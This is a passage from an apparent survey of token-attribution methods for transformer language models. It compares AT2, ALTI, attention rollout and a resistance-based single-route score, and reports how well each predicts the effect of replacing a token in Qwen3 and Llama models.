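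AT2 doesn't use value vectors, but its coefficients may capture some of the same information as distance, length and projection, so its results may be weaker evidence against those measures than they seem. If the value vectors in a head have similar lengths, as Mudarisov and colleagues found for tokens other than sinks, one number per head can capture how strongly that head's contributions usually affect the output. It can't capture differences in direction between two tokens that the head attends to equally. We can't tell from this study whether those differences would improve the predictions, because none of its baselines uses distances or value vectors. AT2 also has an advantage over ALTI because it learns from the same kind of removal that the tests use, and ALTI doesn't.

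### Predicting the effect of replacing a token

Replacing a token with a similar one avoids some of the problems with deletion, because the prompt keeps its length and form. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, used replacement to test scores that trace attention through the layers. Some of their prompts list entries such as "river: M" and ask for the letter that goes with one key. Others contain a Wikipedia paragraph and a question about it that has a one-word answer. For 12 tokens in each prompt, they made two random replacements and measured how much each one changed the model's support for the answer.

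Their own score uses a single route from each token to the answer. It starts from the same table as attention rollout and treats each share as the conductance of a wire. A connection's resistance is 1 divided by its share, and a route's resistance is the sum of its connections' resistances. A token's score is 1 divided by the resistance of the route with the lowest resistance.

In the two-word example used for attention rollout, word 1's best route to position 2 has shares of 0.4 and 0.7, which gives a resistance of 1/0.4 + 1/0.7 = 3.93 and a score of 0.25. Word 2's best route has shares of 0.6 and 0.7, which gives a resistance of 3.10 and a score of 0.32. Word 2 therefore ranks first under the single-route score, but word 1 ranks first under rollout, by 0.52 to 0.48, because rollout adds up word 1's two moderately good routes.

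On 576 new prompts for three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-3B, the rank correlation between this score and the measured effects was 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the dataset. Rollout's correlation never exceeded 0.37. Jin and colleagues chose the comparisons with rollout and two other baselines before measuring the effects, which makes the result more trustworthy. Such effects are noisy, since those measured with two different replacements for the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71.

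Rollout failed mainly because it favoured early tokens, which have many more routes to the answer. ALTI and ALTI-Logit may share this bias, since they multiply their tables in the same way.

Much of the single-route score's success comes from separating the relevant entries from the filler. In the list prompts, marking the tokens of the relevant entries would give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than the score's own correlation. Among the other tokens, the score's correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. The experiments were also limited to prompts of at most 307 tokens and models of at most 4 billion parameters.

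Jin and colleagues cite ALTI but don't test it or any other distance-based score. They did try replacing the plain attention weights with Kobayashi and colleagues' correction, which includes the length of the value vectors. This made little difference on the list prompts and lowered the results on Wikipedia text from 0.68 to 0.57 for Qwen3 and from 0.67 to 0.65 for Llama. The experiment leaves open whether also accounting for the vectors' direction would help.

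The same setup would allow a fairly direct comparison of distance and projection. One could fill the table with ALTI's shares in one run and projection shares (with negative values set to zero) in another, keeping the routes and measured effects the same. Any difference in the correlations would then come from how each method scores a token within a layer.
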